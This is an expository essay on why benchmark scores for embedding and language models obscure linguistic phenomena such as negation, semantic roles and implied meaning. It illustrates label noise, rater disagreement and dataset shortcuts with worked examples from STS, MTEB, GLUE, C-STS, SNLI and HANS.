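# Why text benchmark scores hide the linguistic phenomena they claim to measure

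## How embeddings and language models are scored

A text benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for turning a model's outputs into a score. A language model takes in text and produces text, while an embedding model turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Computers can then compare texts by comparing their embeddings. Search engines and chatbots that look up documents before answering depend on embeddings.

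People choosing between embedding models, or between language models, usually compare a single aggregate score, which summarises results over many test items or datasets. Critics object that this score gives little information about whether a model handles particular features of meaning, such as negation or who did what to whom.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent embedding model from Google. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of numbers for each token in its context, averages those lists into one, converts the average to 768 numbers and rescales them so their squares sum to 1. A five-word sentence and a document of several pages both become 768 numbers. Training adjusts the model so that texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, get similar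 lists. None of the 768 positions is reserved for negation or for who did what to whom.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine runs from −1 to 1, and pairs with higher values count as more alike.

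Suppose three texts have the three-dimensional embeddings (2, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2) and (1, −2, 0). The first two each have length √9 = 3. Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. The first and third have a dot product of 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so their cosine is 0. A search engine given the first text as a query would rank the second above the third. The score of 0.89 doesn't show what kind of difference between the first two texts keeps it below 1.

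### From sentence pairs to a correlation

Researchers evaluate such cosines by comparing them with human judgments. The standard task is semantic textual similarity (STS). In *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), five crowd workers rate how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning). The average rating becomes the label, whether or not the raters agreed. "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" illustrate a 5. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" illustrate a 2, the score for sentences that share some details but are not equivalent. The STS Benchmark, which the same researchers assembled from six years of shared tasks, contains 8,628 English pairs from news, image captions and web forums.

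A correlation then turns all the pairs into one score. Spearman correlation ranks the pairs once by human rating and once by the model's similarity, and measures how well the two orders agree. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Only order counts. If all of a model's cosines lay between 0.80 and 0.85, it could still score a perfect 1.

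Six pairs that Cer and colleagues list as difficult make a good worked example. The system scores come from the ECNU team's entry, which won the 2017 contest overall. It combined several methods rather than relying on a single cosine, but Spearman correlation still applies because it requires only one score per pair.

| Sentence pair (shortened) | Human rating (rank) | System score (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
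| Cook preparing food / cook making food | 5.0 (1) | 4.1 (3) | 4 |
| Man in a deserted field / man outside in the field | 4.0 (2) | 3.1 (5) | 9 |
| Girl without goggles or cap / girl with goggles and cap | 3.0 (3) | 4.6 (2) | 1 |
| Man carrying a canoe with a dog / dog carrying a man in a canoe | 1.8 (4) | 4.7 (1) | 9 |
| Young girl / young boy with the woman | 1.0 (5) | 3.3 (4) | 1 |
| Kids watching a movie / picture day for the boys | 0.2 (6) | 2.3 (6) | 0 |

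The squared differences add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/210, or about 0.31. The system ranked the man-and-dog pair as the most similar of the six, although the dog does the carrying in one sentence and the man does it in the other. Without that pair and the goggles pair, which tests negation, ρ on the remaining four would be 0.80. These six are hard cases out of 250. Someone who saw only the same entry's score on the full English set, 0.85, would have no reason to suspect these errors. That score is a Pearson correlation, the contest's official measure, which uses the raw scores instead of ranks.

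### What MTEB and MMTEB average

STS was for years the main test of embeddings, although earlier work had found that it predicts other uses poorly. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, therefore built the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark out of 58 datasets in eight task types:

- **STS**, scored by the Spearman correlation between cosines and human ratings, a choice for which they cite Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych (2016), in *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity*.
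- **Retrieval**: find the relevant documents for a query in a large collection. The metric rewards relevant documents in the top ten, more so near the top.
- **Reranking**: sort a short list of relevant and irrelevant texts.
- **Classification**: train a simple classifier on the embeddings and count its correct labels.
- **Clustering**: group texts, then compare the groups with known categories.
- **Pair classification**: decide whether two texts are, for example, duplicates or paraphrases.
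- **Bitext mining**: match sentences with their translations.
- **Summarization**: score machine-written summaries by their closeness to human-written ones, and correlate those scores with human assessments.

In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe a multilingual expansion of MTEB to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The new task types are multilabel classification, where a text can have several labels, and instruction retrieval, where the model must follow an instruction about what to find. The team also selected smaller benchmarks from these tasks, including a multilingual one with 132 tasks and an English one with 41. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard for embedding models.

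All these task types are things people do with embeddings. None is a feature of language. There is no column for negation.

The leaderboard combines results in more than one way. Mean (Task) averages over all tasks, where a task is a single dataset with its scoring code. Mean (Type) first averages within each task type and then across types. The choice matters because 43 of the 132 multilingual tasks are classification and only 16 are STS. On this benchmark, Schechter Vera and colleagues report a Mean (Task) of 61.36 for their new model and 61.15 for its predecessor, but the new model has the lower Mean (Type), 53.82 against 54.31. MMTEB's own ranking uses a third procedure, the Borda count, which ranks the models on each task and combines those rankings. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) argues that model rankings "depend critically"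 on the aggregation procedure, since the datasets use different metrics.

It isn't obvious that an MTEB score should be judged against 100. In *HUME*, El Assadi (2025) had people complete 16 of the MTEB datasets. They averaged 77.6%, and the best of 13 embedding models averaged 80.1%. This difference doesn't establish that the model understands text better than people do, because results varied a good deal by dataset and models struggled in some languages for which little text is available.

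### GLUE and its successors

Language models also get aggregate scores. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks: one on grammaticality, one on the sentiment of film reviews, two on paraphrase, the STS Benchmark, and four on natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, the model classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (some datasets merge the last two answers). The leaderboard ranks models by the plain average of their nine task scores.

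GLUE also came with a smaller test that did not count towards the average. It contains 1,100 handwritten NLI examples, each tagged with the phenomena it demonstrates, such as negation, quantifiers or the core arguments of a verb. The best baseline on the leaderboard, a model that learned all nine tasks jointly, averaged 70.0 on the main tasks but scored only 0.22 on the tagged examples, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar model trained separately for each task averaged only 66.5 but scored 0.28 on the tagged examples. The gap was wider on double negation, where the joint model scored 0.05 and the other 0.42. This comparison has limits, because the tagged examples tested only each model's NLI component, and the separately trained model was also better on the main NLI task. Both models are also long obsolete. Still, anyone who chose between them by leaderboard average in 2018 would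 have chosen the one that handled double negation worse.

Models soon outgrew GLUE, and later suites moved on to knowledge, reasoning and practical work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current example, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category weighted 25%. Models change code in open-source projects, answer questions about long PDF files and work through simulated business projects. Some components count passed software tests, while another converts a rating from head-to-head comparisons into a score. No component isolates a linguistic phenomenon. If a model overlooks a "not" on page 40 of a PDF, it may well fail the question, but the index doesn't distinguish that error from bad arithmetic.

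### Five phenomena

A linguistic phenomenon is a regular feature of language that affects meaning or grammaticality. Much of the evidence about benchmarks concerns these five:

| Phenomenon | Sentence | Changed sentence | The change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The snake bites the tiger. | The snake does not bite the tiger. | The second sentence denies the first. |
| Semantic roles | The snake bites the tiger. | The tiger bites the snake. | The biter (agent) and the bitten (patient) trade places. |
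| Antonyms | The big snake bites the tiger. | The small snake bites the tiger. | A word gives way to its opposite. |
| Hypernyms | The snake bites the tiger. | The animal bites the tiger. | A broader term replaces a narrower one. |
| Quantifiers | All snakes bite. | Some snakes bite. | The claim covers fewer snakes. |

Each change keeps most of the words, and the role swap keeps all of them, so a method that only checks which words occur would treat the original and swapped sentences as identical. The phenomena also interact. "The snake bites the tiger" entails that an animal bites the tiger, but negation reverses the inference, so if no animal bites the tiger, then no snake does.

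### Two forms of the critique

The snake and tiger example comes from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), which objects that such phenomena "remain opaque" in current benchmarks. "Opaque" can mean two different things here.

The weak form of the critique is that a benchmark score measures the phenomenon but mixes it with much else. The canoe pair is an example. Word order decides the right answer, the system got it wrong, and the error lowered its correlation. But the score also reflects 249 other pairs, so nobody can identify the mistake from a score of 0.85.

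The strong form of the claim is that the score measures something other than the phenomenon. If word overlap or topic is enough to get the items right, a model can score well without being able to tell who bit whom in a sentence. Test designers treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language technology conferences, warns that weak links between tasks and the phenomena they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims.

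If the weak form is right, the test items already contain the information, and publishing results in finer detail would recover much of it. The strong form would require writing new items, because no breakdown of existing scores would help. Which form is right may vary by phenomenon, even within a single benchmark. The following sections test both forms, beginning with the human label.

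## What a similarity label mixes together

An STS score starts with human ratings, and each rating combines several comparisons in one number. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, write that number as a weighted sum:

rating = Σ wᵢ · simᵢ(s₁, s₂), where Σ wᵢ = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sentences, simᵢ is their similarity in one respect (such as the action or the colour of an object), and wᵢ is the weight a rater gives that respect. Raters choose their own weights, probably without noticing, and nobody records the weights.

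In the canoe pair from the STS Benchmark, for example, the man and the dog trade places. Suppose two raters consider only the action and the participants' parts in it. Both agree that the action is the same, which earns a 5, and that the parts are completely different, which earns a 0.

| | Weight on action | Weight on participants | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 |
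| Rater B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 |

Both raters understood the sentences and agree on how the sentences compare in each respect, but their scores differ by three points on a scale from 0 to 5.

A rater's separate judgments can't be recovered from the overall rating. A 2.5 could come from someone who gave equal weight to a 5 and a 0, or from someone who found the pair middling in both respects. Item-by-item results would show that a model's score differed from the label, but not in which respect. The weights also limit how much a phenomenon can affect the label. If a rater gives the participants a weight of only 0.1, swapping them lowers the rating by at most half a point, and a model that ignored the swap would miss that rater's label by no more than that.

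The formula simplifies by assuming that the respects don't overlap and that their effects add up. Negation fits these assumptions badly, because a rater may feel that a single "not" cancels everything else the sentences share, and no fixed set of weights can reproduce that.

Instructions can also influence the weights. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), language models rate the similarity of documents that differ in one sentence. Switching to the STS rubric, or dropping the descriptions of the score bands, changed how strongly the ratings responded to each experimental factor but not the direction. This is roughly what we would expect if a rubric mostly shifts weights.

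### Naming the respect

To address this, Deshpande and colleagues told raters which aspect to compare by adding a short condition to each sentence pair. They called the task conditional semantic textual similarity (C-STS). For example, a sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer riding a wave get a 5 for "the base of the object", since both stand on a board, and a 1 for "the way the object is propelled".

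The researchers took sentence pairs from image captions. For each pair, one group of crowd workers wrote a condition that made the sentences similar and another that made them dissimilar. Other workers then rated the similarity from 1 to 5. The dataset has 18,908 items. On a sample of 100, three raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect.

Models did very badly on C-STS at first. SimCSE, an embedding model, had a Spearman correlation (multiplied by 100) of 88.1 on the STS Benchmark and 1.9 on C-STS. The C-STS score is so close to zero because every pair appears once with a high rating and once with a low one, so a model that ignores the condition gives the pair the same score both times. Training on C-STS data raised SimCSE to 47.5. GPT-4 reached 43.6 with a few examples in its prompt.

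Two years later the scores had hardly improved. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLi-RL*, used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen3-8B on the task and got 48.2, less than a point above the 2023 result. Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Focusing Condition*, used embeddings from a language model without training it on C-STS. They put the condition in the prompt, then removed the part of the embedding that the model would have produced without the condition, and got 37.9.

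It would be easy to conclude that models can't compare sentences in one respect at a time. But the labels are at least as much to blame. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, re-annotated the 2,834 validation items and disagreed with the original label on 55% of them. The old and new labels had a correlation of only 49.2. A model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would therefore score about 49 against the old ones, which is close to where the best systems got stuck. (A model trained on the old labels could in principle pass that mark by learning their quirks.)

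Some of the errors were plain mistakes. In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) checked 300 of the human ratings and judged 69 inaccurate. Other conditions were still ambiguous. If the condition is the number of people, and one sentence has two people and the other three, a rater can call the numbers close or unequal.

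Song and colleagues report results on the original test and on a cleaned part of the validation set:

| Model | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 43.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, examples in the prompt | 37.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 76.1 |

Nobody trained the first two models on the task, so their gains of more than 20 points came only from changing the test. The tests differ in their sentences as well as their labels, but the different sentences are unlikely to explain gains this large.

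Bad labels don't fully explain low scores, though. *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose embedding model, on cleaned data. The model scored 24.6 as released and 79.9 after training on the task. The 79.9 may be somewhat too high, because the cleaning combined human ratings with ratings from two language models. The 24.6 suggests that an embedding model can do well on general similarity without being very good at judging similarity in one respect on request.

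C-STS is also less informative about linguistic phenomena than its design might suggest. Tu and colleagues found that ten features, led by "type" and "number", account for 88% of the conditions. Asking how many people are in a picture does little to test whether a model handles negation or semantic roles.

### Similar or merely related

Even when raters use the same weights, some may rate how similar two things are while others rate how related they are. Similar things are alike, whereas related things only need to have something to do with each other. Clothes and closets, for example, are related but not very similar.

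WordSim-353, a collection of word pairs, largely rewards relatedness, while Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015) built another, SimLex-999, to measure similarity alone. On scales from 0 to 10, "clothes" and "closet" score 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999. "Coast" and "shore", which are similar as well as related, score about 9 in both. Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" are difficult for any model that learns from relatedness, because they are closely related but not similar.

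The same split exists for sentences. STS raters judge how close two sentences are to being equivalent. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that the scores in SICK, a 2014 dataset of sentence pairs, reflect relatedness instead. "The snake bites the tiger" and "The snake does not bite the tiger" are closely related, since they concern the same animals and the same event. A high relatedness score for them would be correct, so a model that overlooked the "not" would be penalized very little.

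Benchmarks often group similarity and relatedness together. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) defines STS as equivalence but lists SICK's relatedness scores among its STS datasets. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) averages SICK with nine other datasets into one STS mean. The language model Qwen3.6-27B trails Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 3.8 points on the STS Benchmark (89.6 against 93.4) and by 12 points on SICK (76.4 against 88.4). The gap may be wider on SICK because the language model's scores reflect similarity while the labels record relatedness, or because the embedding model was trained on data more like SICK, but the combined mean can't distinguish between these explanations.

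### What averaging raters removes

The STS Benchmark, like almost all STS datasets, includes only the average of people's ratings for each pair. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how people had disagreed, so they asked 15 language-technology researchers to rate some pairs again.

For the canoe pair, the ratings ran from 0.0 to 3.5, with a mean of 1.7, close to the original label of 1.8. In the two-respect example above, that range corresponds to weights of 0 to 0.7 on the action. The real raters may also have disagreed about how different the participants' parts were. Either way, the mean is a compromise between ratings that mostly lay well away from it. Only one person gave a 1.8, two gave a 1.5, and nobody else came within 0.3 of the mean.

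Quite different sets of ratings can have the same mean. Five ratings of 3 have a mean of 3, but so do 2, 4, 2, 4 and 3, and so do 1, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5, where four people agree and one disagrees.

To study this on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues collected 150,000 ratings for about 15,000 Chinese sentence pairs. Four trained annotators rated every pair, and 15 more rated the 40% of pairs on which the first four ratings had a standard deviation above 0.5. The researchers had looked for ambiguous pairs, so the 40% is not an estimate for ordinary benchmarks. In a sample of the contested pairs, the disagreement remained large even with 19 raters. This counts against the usual assumption that every pair has one true score and that the spread around it is noise.

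However, few of these averages combine two opposing groups of raters. When the researchers fitted statistical models to the contested ratings, only about 11% of the pairs they held back for testing had a substantial second cluster. For most pairs, the mean is a fair summary of the centre of a broad spread of opinion, but it doesn't show how wide that spread was.

That width matters for judging a model's mistakes. For two versions of a headline about Kenya's Supreme Court, one of which abbreviates the court's name to "SC", all 15 ratings lay between 4.5 and 5.0, so a model that gives this pair a 3.5 is clearly wrong. Correlation with the average ratings treats a 3.5 for the canoe pair as a worse answer because it is further from the mean, even though two of the 15 raters gave that pair exactly 3.5.

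### Scoring above the raters

The same problem affects comparisons between models and people. In El Assadi's HUME study, people came fourth, behind three embedding models. On English STS, people scored 83.1 and the best model scored 88.5. The model's higher score does not necessarily show superhuman understanding.

The canoe pair suggests another reading, because a program that had memorised the number 1.7 would come closer to the average than any of the 15 people did. People apply their own weights to each pair, and a model trained on thousands of averaged ratings can learn the typical weights. It can then predict the average opinion better than an individual can, without necessarily understanding the sentences any better.

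Other tasks in HUME have a similar problem. In one, two annotators grouped scientific papers by subject. Their groupings agreed no more than chance would predict, and they scored 49.2, while the models scored 84.6. A paper on learning from sound and video could reasonably go under computer vision, machine learning or audio processing, but the answer key follows one set of subject categories. El Assadi argues that models do best relative to people where people agree least, and that they do this by reproducing patterns in the labels.

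HUME's results only partly support this. In English reranking, the best model beat the annotators 96.4 to 87.2 even though the annotators agreed well, so label noise is a poor explanation there. The models may have been better at the task, or the annotators may have done worse because they had no special training and, for many datasets, no detailed original guidelines. In Arabic STS, people outscored the models 67.5 to 40.9.

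All of these figures are rough, because each task had only 20 to 50 items and one or two annotators, all co-authors of the study. HUME is most useful as a warning that a score above the human score should be reported with the level of agreement between the human annotators.

### Meaning that the words don't state

Annotators may all give almost no weight to some aspects of similarity. STS guidelines cover equivalence, details and topic, but not what a speaker implies or whose side the speaker is on.

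Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that embedding research neglects this implicit meaning in both its training data and its benchmarks. They divide it into three levels. The first is pragmatics, or what an utterance conveys in context. For example, "Bart managed to pass the test" suggests that nobody expected him to. The second is stance, the speaker's attitude. The third is social meaning, such as the group membership that a dialect word signals or the political slant of an article.

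They tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets, with a bag of tokens as the baseline. A bag of tokens records which tokens a text contains and ignores their order. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Random | Bag of tokens | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning | 48.5 | 56.5 | 80.3 |
| Presupposition | 54.1 | 75.3 | 87.7 |
| Reference | 38.8 | 48.2 | 70.4 |
| Stance | 51.3 | 73.4 | 83.7 |
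| Implicit hate speech | 27.5 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Social bias | 59.2 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Political bias | 34.5 | 41.6 | 71.5 |

Sun and colleagues describe the models' gains as marginal. That is fair for the weakest model, which averaged 64.8 against 62.2 for the bag of tokens, but it understates the strongest, which averaged 75.2. A gain of 30 points on political bias isn't marginal either. The gains are small on hate speech and social bias, but people disagree about what counts as hateful or biased, so noisy labels could be lowering the scores there.

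The comparison with ordinary benchmarks is more persuasive. Sun and colleagues report much larger gains over the same baseline on MTEB's classification tasks than on implicit meaning, and OpenAI's embedding models did comparatively well on implicit meaning despite ranking lower on MTEB. A model's general score is evidently a poor guide to how sensitive it is to what speakers imply.

Someone could accept nearly all of this and still defend the general label. The developers of a general-purpose embedding model don't know what its users will look for, and the average of many people's weightings is a sensible guess. Sun and colleagues concede that surface meaning may be enough for many kinds of search, recommendation and clustering, and that implicit meaning could be left to large language models. They answer that embeddings often determine which texts a language model gets to read, so a distinction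 lost at that stage may not be recoverable.

Averaged similarity ratings are easier to defend for training than for measurement. They may well be the best thing to train a general tool on, although the right weights for different aspects of similarity depend on the use. But a model can agree closely with those ratings while ignoring any aspect that the average rater weights lightly. If who bit whom is one of those aspects, a model can get it wrong every time and still have a high STS score.

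## Test items that can be solved without the phenomenon

Even a correctly labeled item reveals little about a phenomenon if a model can ignore the phenomenon and still answer correctly. In one benchmark item, a man "with no shirt on" is performing with a baton, and the model must decide whether this implies that a man is doing things with a baton. The pair contains a negation, but the implication holds whether or not the man is wearing a shirt, so a model that deleted every "no" from its input would still answer correctly.

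### Negations that don't affect the answer

The baton pair comes from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 NLI pairs. Each pair has a premise, which the model must take as true, and a hypothesis, which it must judge given the premise. In SNLI, the premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) examines SNLI alongside RTE, which is much smaller, and MNLI, which covers ten genres, including fiction and conversation.

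They first counted sentences that contain a negation. In ordinary English, the share ranged from 9% in Wikipedia to 30% in written conversations. They then read 100 pairs with negation from each collection and called a negation unimportant if removing it left the right answer unchanged. Finally, they tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after training it separately on each collection.

| | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
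|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a negation | 7.2% | 1.2% | 22.6% |
| Unimportant negations | 76% | 48% | 52% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy, all items | 75.8 | 91.6 | 87.9 |
| Items with a negation | 78.1 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| New pairs with added negations | 62.5 | 51.9 | 66.7 |

SNLI has few negations because it is built from image captions, which describe what is in a picture rather than what is missing from it. MNLI has about as many negations as ordinary English, but half of them don't affect the correct answer.

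To make the new pairs in the last row, Hossain and colleagues took 500 items from each collection, added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and labelled the results by hand. RoBERTa lost 21 points on the MNLI version. On the RTE and SNLI versions, it scored below a program that always gives the most common answer. Training on about 1,000 of the new pairs greatly improved accuracy on RTE and SNLI but raised it on MNLI only from 64.0 to 67.3, perhaps because 1,000 pairs are few compared with MNLI's 390,000 training pairs.

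The 88.0 in the table is the score a benchmark would publish if it tagged its items by phenomenon and reported negation separately. It would have made RoBERTa appear to handle negation well. A separate score for a phenomenon measures that phenomenon only if someone has checked that the answers depend on it.

The STS Benchmark has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, found negation in 7.1% of the benchmark's sentences. In the validation set, 225 pairs contain a negation, but 95.6% of those negations are unimportant, which leaves about ten pairs where negation matters. RoBERTa's Spearman correlation was 0.62 on those pairs and 0.84 on the pairs with unimportant negations, but ten pairs are too few for a reliable correlation. As the weak form of the critique holds, the benchmark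 does contain information about negation, but so little that publishing results item by item would hardly help.

These counts still hold in 2026 because the sentences haven't changed, and developers still report STS Benchmark scores. The counts don't cover the hundreds of newer datasets in MMTEB. RoBERTa's accuracy also doesn't show how current language models, which are far more capable, would do on the new pairs.

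### Shuffled words

Swapping "the snake" and "the tiger" in a sentence can change who does what to whom while keeping the same words, so an English test of semantic roles has to require word order. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) checked in *Out of Order* whether the tasks in GLUE require it.

"Out of Order" trained classifiers built on three language models (BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successors RoBERTa and ALBERT) on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers. For each classifier, it kept only items the classifier got right, with equal numbers of both answers, so accuracy on the unaltered items was 100% and guessing would give 50%. It then randomly shuffled the words of one sentence in each item and ran the classifier again. In another version, it only swapped two nouns, turning "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung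 marijuana?"

| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | After swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Does the text entail the hypothesis? (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Are the questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Are the sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4 | 94.3 |

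Some of the unchanged answers are legitimate. Two questions that weren't duplicates before the shuffle aren't duplicates after it. But non-duplicates make up only half of the QQP items, so they can contribute at most 50 of the 83.2 points. The other 33.2 must come from the duplicates, which means that the classifiers still accepted about two thirds of those after one of the questions had become word salad. Pham and colleagues turn the same reasoning into a score for sensitivity to word order:

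s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy of guessing, here 50. It comes to 0.99 for grammaticality, 0.34 for duplicate questions and 0.21 for QNLI.

On the STS Benchmark, shuffling one sentence of every pair lowered the Spearman correlation (multiplied by 100) from 89.7 to 87.8. Swapping two nouns, the edit closest to a swap of semantic roles, lowered it to 88.9. A rank correlation could hide a strong reaction, because a model that gave every damaged pair a score two points lower would keep the same ranking. Pham and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the scores had nearly the same distribution before and after.

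Models kept nearly all of their score when the words in one sentence of each pair were scrambled, so a good score is little evidence that a model knows who did what to whom. The result mainly reflects a weakness in the items, which models can usually answer by guessing from the words alone. It isn't necessarily a defect in the models, since people can also often guess what a scrambled sentence was about.

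Not all benchmarks can be solved without word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) responded to several studies in which models trained on shuffled text did well on GLUE. They found that those models had retained some information about the original order, and that a variety of tasks outside GLUE require it. Many current tests of language models, such as coding tests, also require word order, since a program with its symbols in random order won't run. But the STS Benchmark has the same sentence pairs as in 2020, so if a BERT classifier could do without word order on them then, a newer embedding model can now, though it may still use it.

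*Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports that moving 5% of the words by up to five positions lowers large language models' accuracy by only 0.6%, though this is a much milder change than a full shuffle. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly but fail to put it back in order, so they can evidently often interpret it from the words alone. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) finds that scores also change when the parts of a sentence are rearranged without altering its truth conditions. A model can therefore react to word order without using it to work out the meaning. None of the three papers repeats the full shuffle on a benchmark now used to choose embedding models.

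### Cues that give the answer away

A model may also predict the label from something else in the item. In the best-known demonstration, from 2018, two teams, one led by Adam Poliak and the other by Suchin Gururangan, trained NLI classifiers on the hypotheses alone. It should be impossible to tell whether one sentence entails another from only one of them. Yet on SNLI, Poliak's classifier beat always guessing the most common answer by 35 points, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) report in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their own hypothesis-only model, built on RoBERTa, got 70% right, compared with 91% for a model given both sentences.

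The crowd workers who wrote SNLI used some words more often with certain labels. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) mentions "no", "sleeping" and "cat" as words that often occur in contradictions, the last presumably because a cat is an easy way to contradict a photo of a dog. Of the SNLI pairs that contain a negation, 58% are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. A correctly labeled item that contains a negation can therefore reward a model for spotting the "not" without working out what it negates.

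That 58% comes from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a study of InferSent, a model that turns each sentence into an embedding and then classifies the pair of embeddings. After training on SNLI, InferSent scored 84.8% on the SNLI test set. The researchers then tested it on 44,010 pairs of sentences that make comparisons. In the simplest kind, the premise is "The woman is more cheerful than the man", and the hypothesis either repeats it or says "The man is more cheerful than the woman". Both hypotheses use the same words, so a method that ignores word order can't do better than 50%.

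InferSent labelled most of these pairs as entailments and scored 50.4%. When one sentence had "more" and the other "less", it tended to answer contradiction regardless of the order of the woman and the man, and again scored about 50%. It scored 45.2% on pairs that differed by a "not".

These rules are wrong, but they work on SNLI. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest lexical overlap, only 8.5% are contradictions, and pairs that contain antonyms are contradictions 61% of the time. When Dasgupta and colleagues retrained the model on SNLI plus 40,000 comparisons, such as who is more cheerful, it got more than 99% of new comparisons right, but its SNLI score stayed at about 85%. The SNLI score therefore barely reflected whether the model could make these comparisons.

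McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the overlap rule on a wider range of sentences. Their dataset, HANS, targets the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, along with two narrower versions:

- **Subsequence**: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which doesn't entail "The actor danced".
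- **Constituent**: the premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't entail "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI favors the overlap rule, because 2,158 training pairs support it and only 261 contradict it. HANS removes this imbalance. McCoy and colleagues generated its 30,000 pairs from templates, and the rules give the right answer for half of them. They chose nouns and verbs so that anyone in the sentences could plausibly do anything to anyone else, which prevents a model from relying on what usually happens.

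BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 84%. On HANS, it was nearly perfect on most kinds of pair where the rules give the right answer. It scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", because it always judged that one sentence entailed the other. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers made errors about equally often where the rules work and where they fail, so people find some of these sentences hard but don't seem to be following the overlap rule.

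BERT still does poorly on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained it on MNLI again and got about 52% overall, compared with 74% for RoBERTa. But few people would now choose either model to reason about text. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six Llama and Mistral models on HANS, SNLI, MNLI and two other NLI datasets. Accuracy was poor on nearly all the datasets with no worked examples in the prompt, and much better with even one. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so the poor results may mostly reflect confusion about the task. The researchers also read 40 of the MNLI items that the largest model got wrong, and found all of them open to interpretation. For models of this size, errors on MNLI have more to do with ambiguous labels than with word overlap.

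NLI has nearly disappeared from the headline scores, and nobody picks a language model by its MNLI accuracy any more. Madaan and colleagues found that, among major language model releases up to 2024, only GPT-3's included an NLI result. Researchers still use HANS to look for shortcuts, as in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025).

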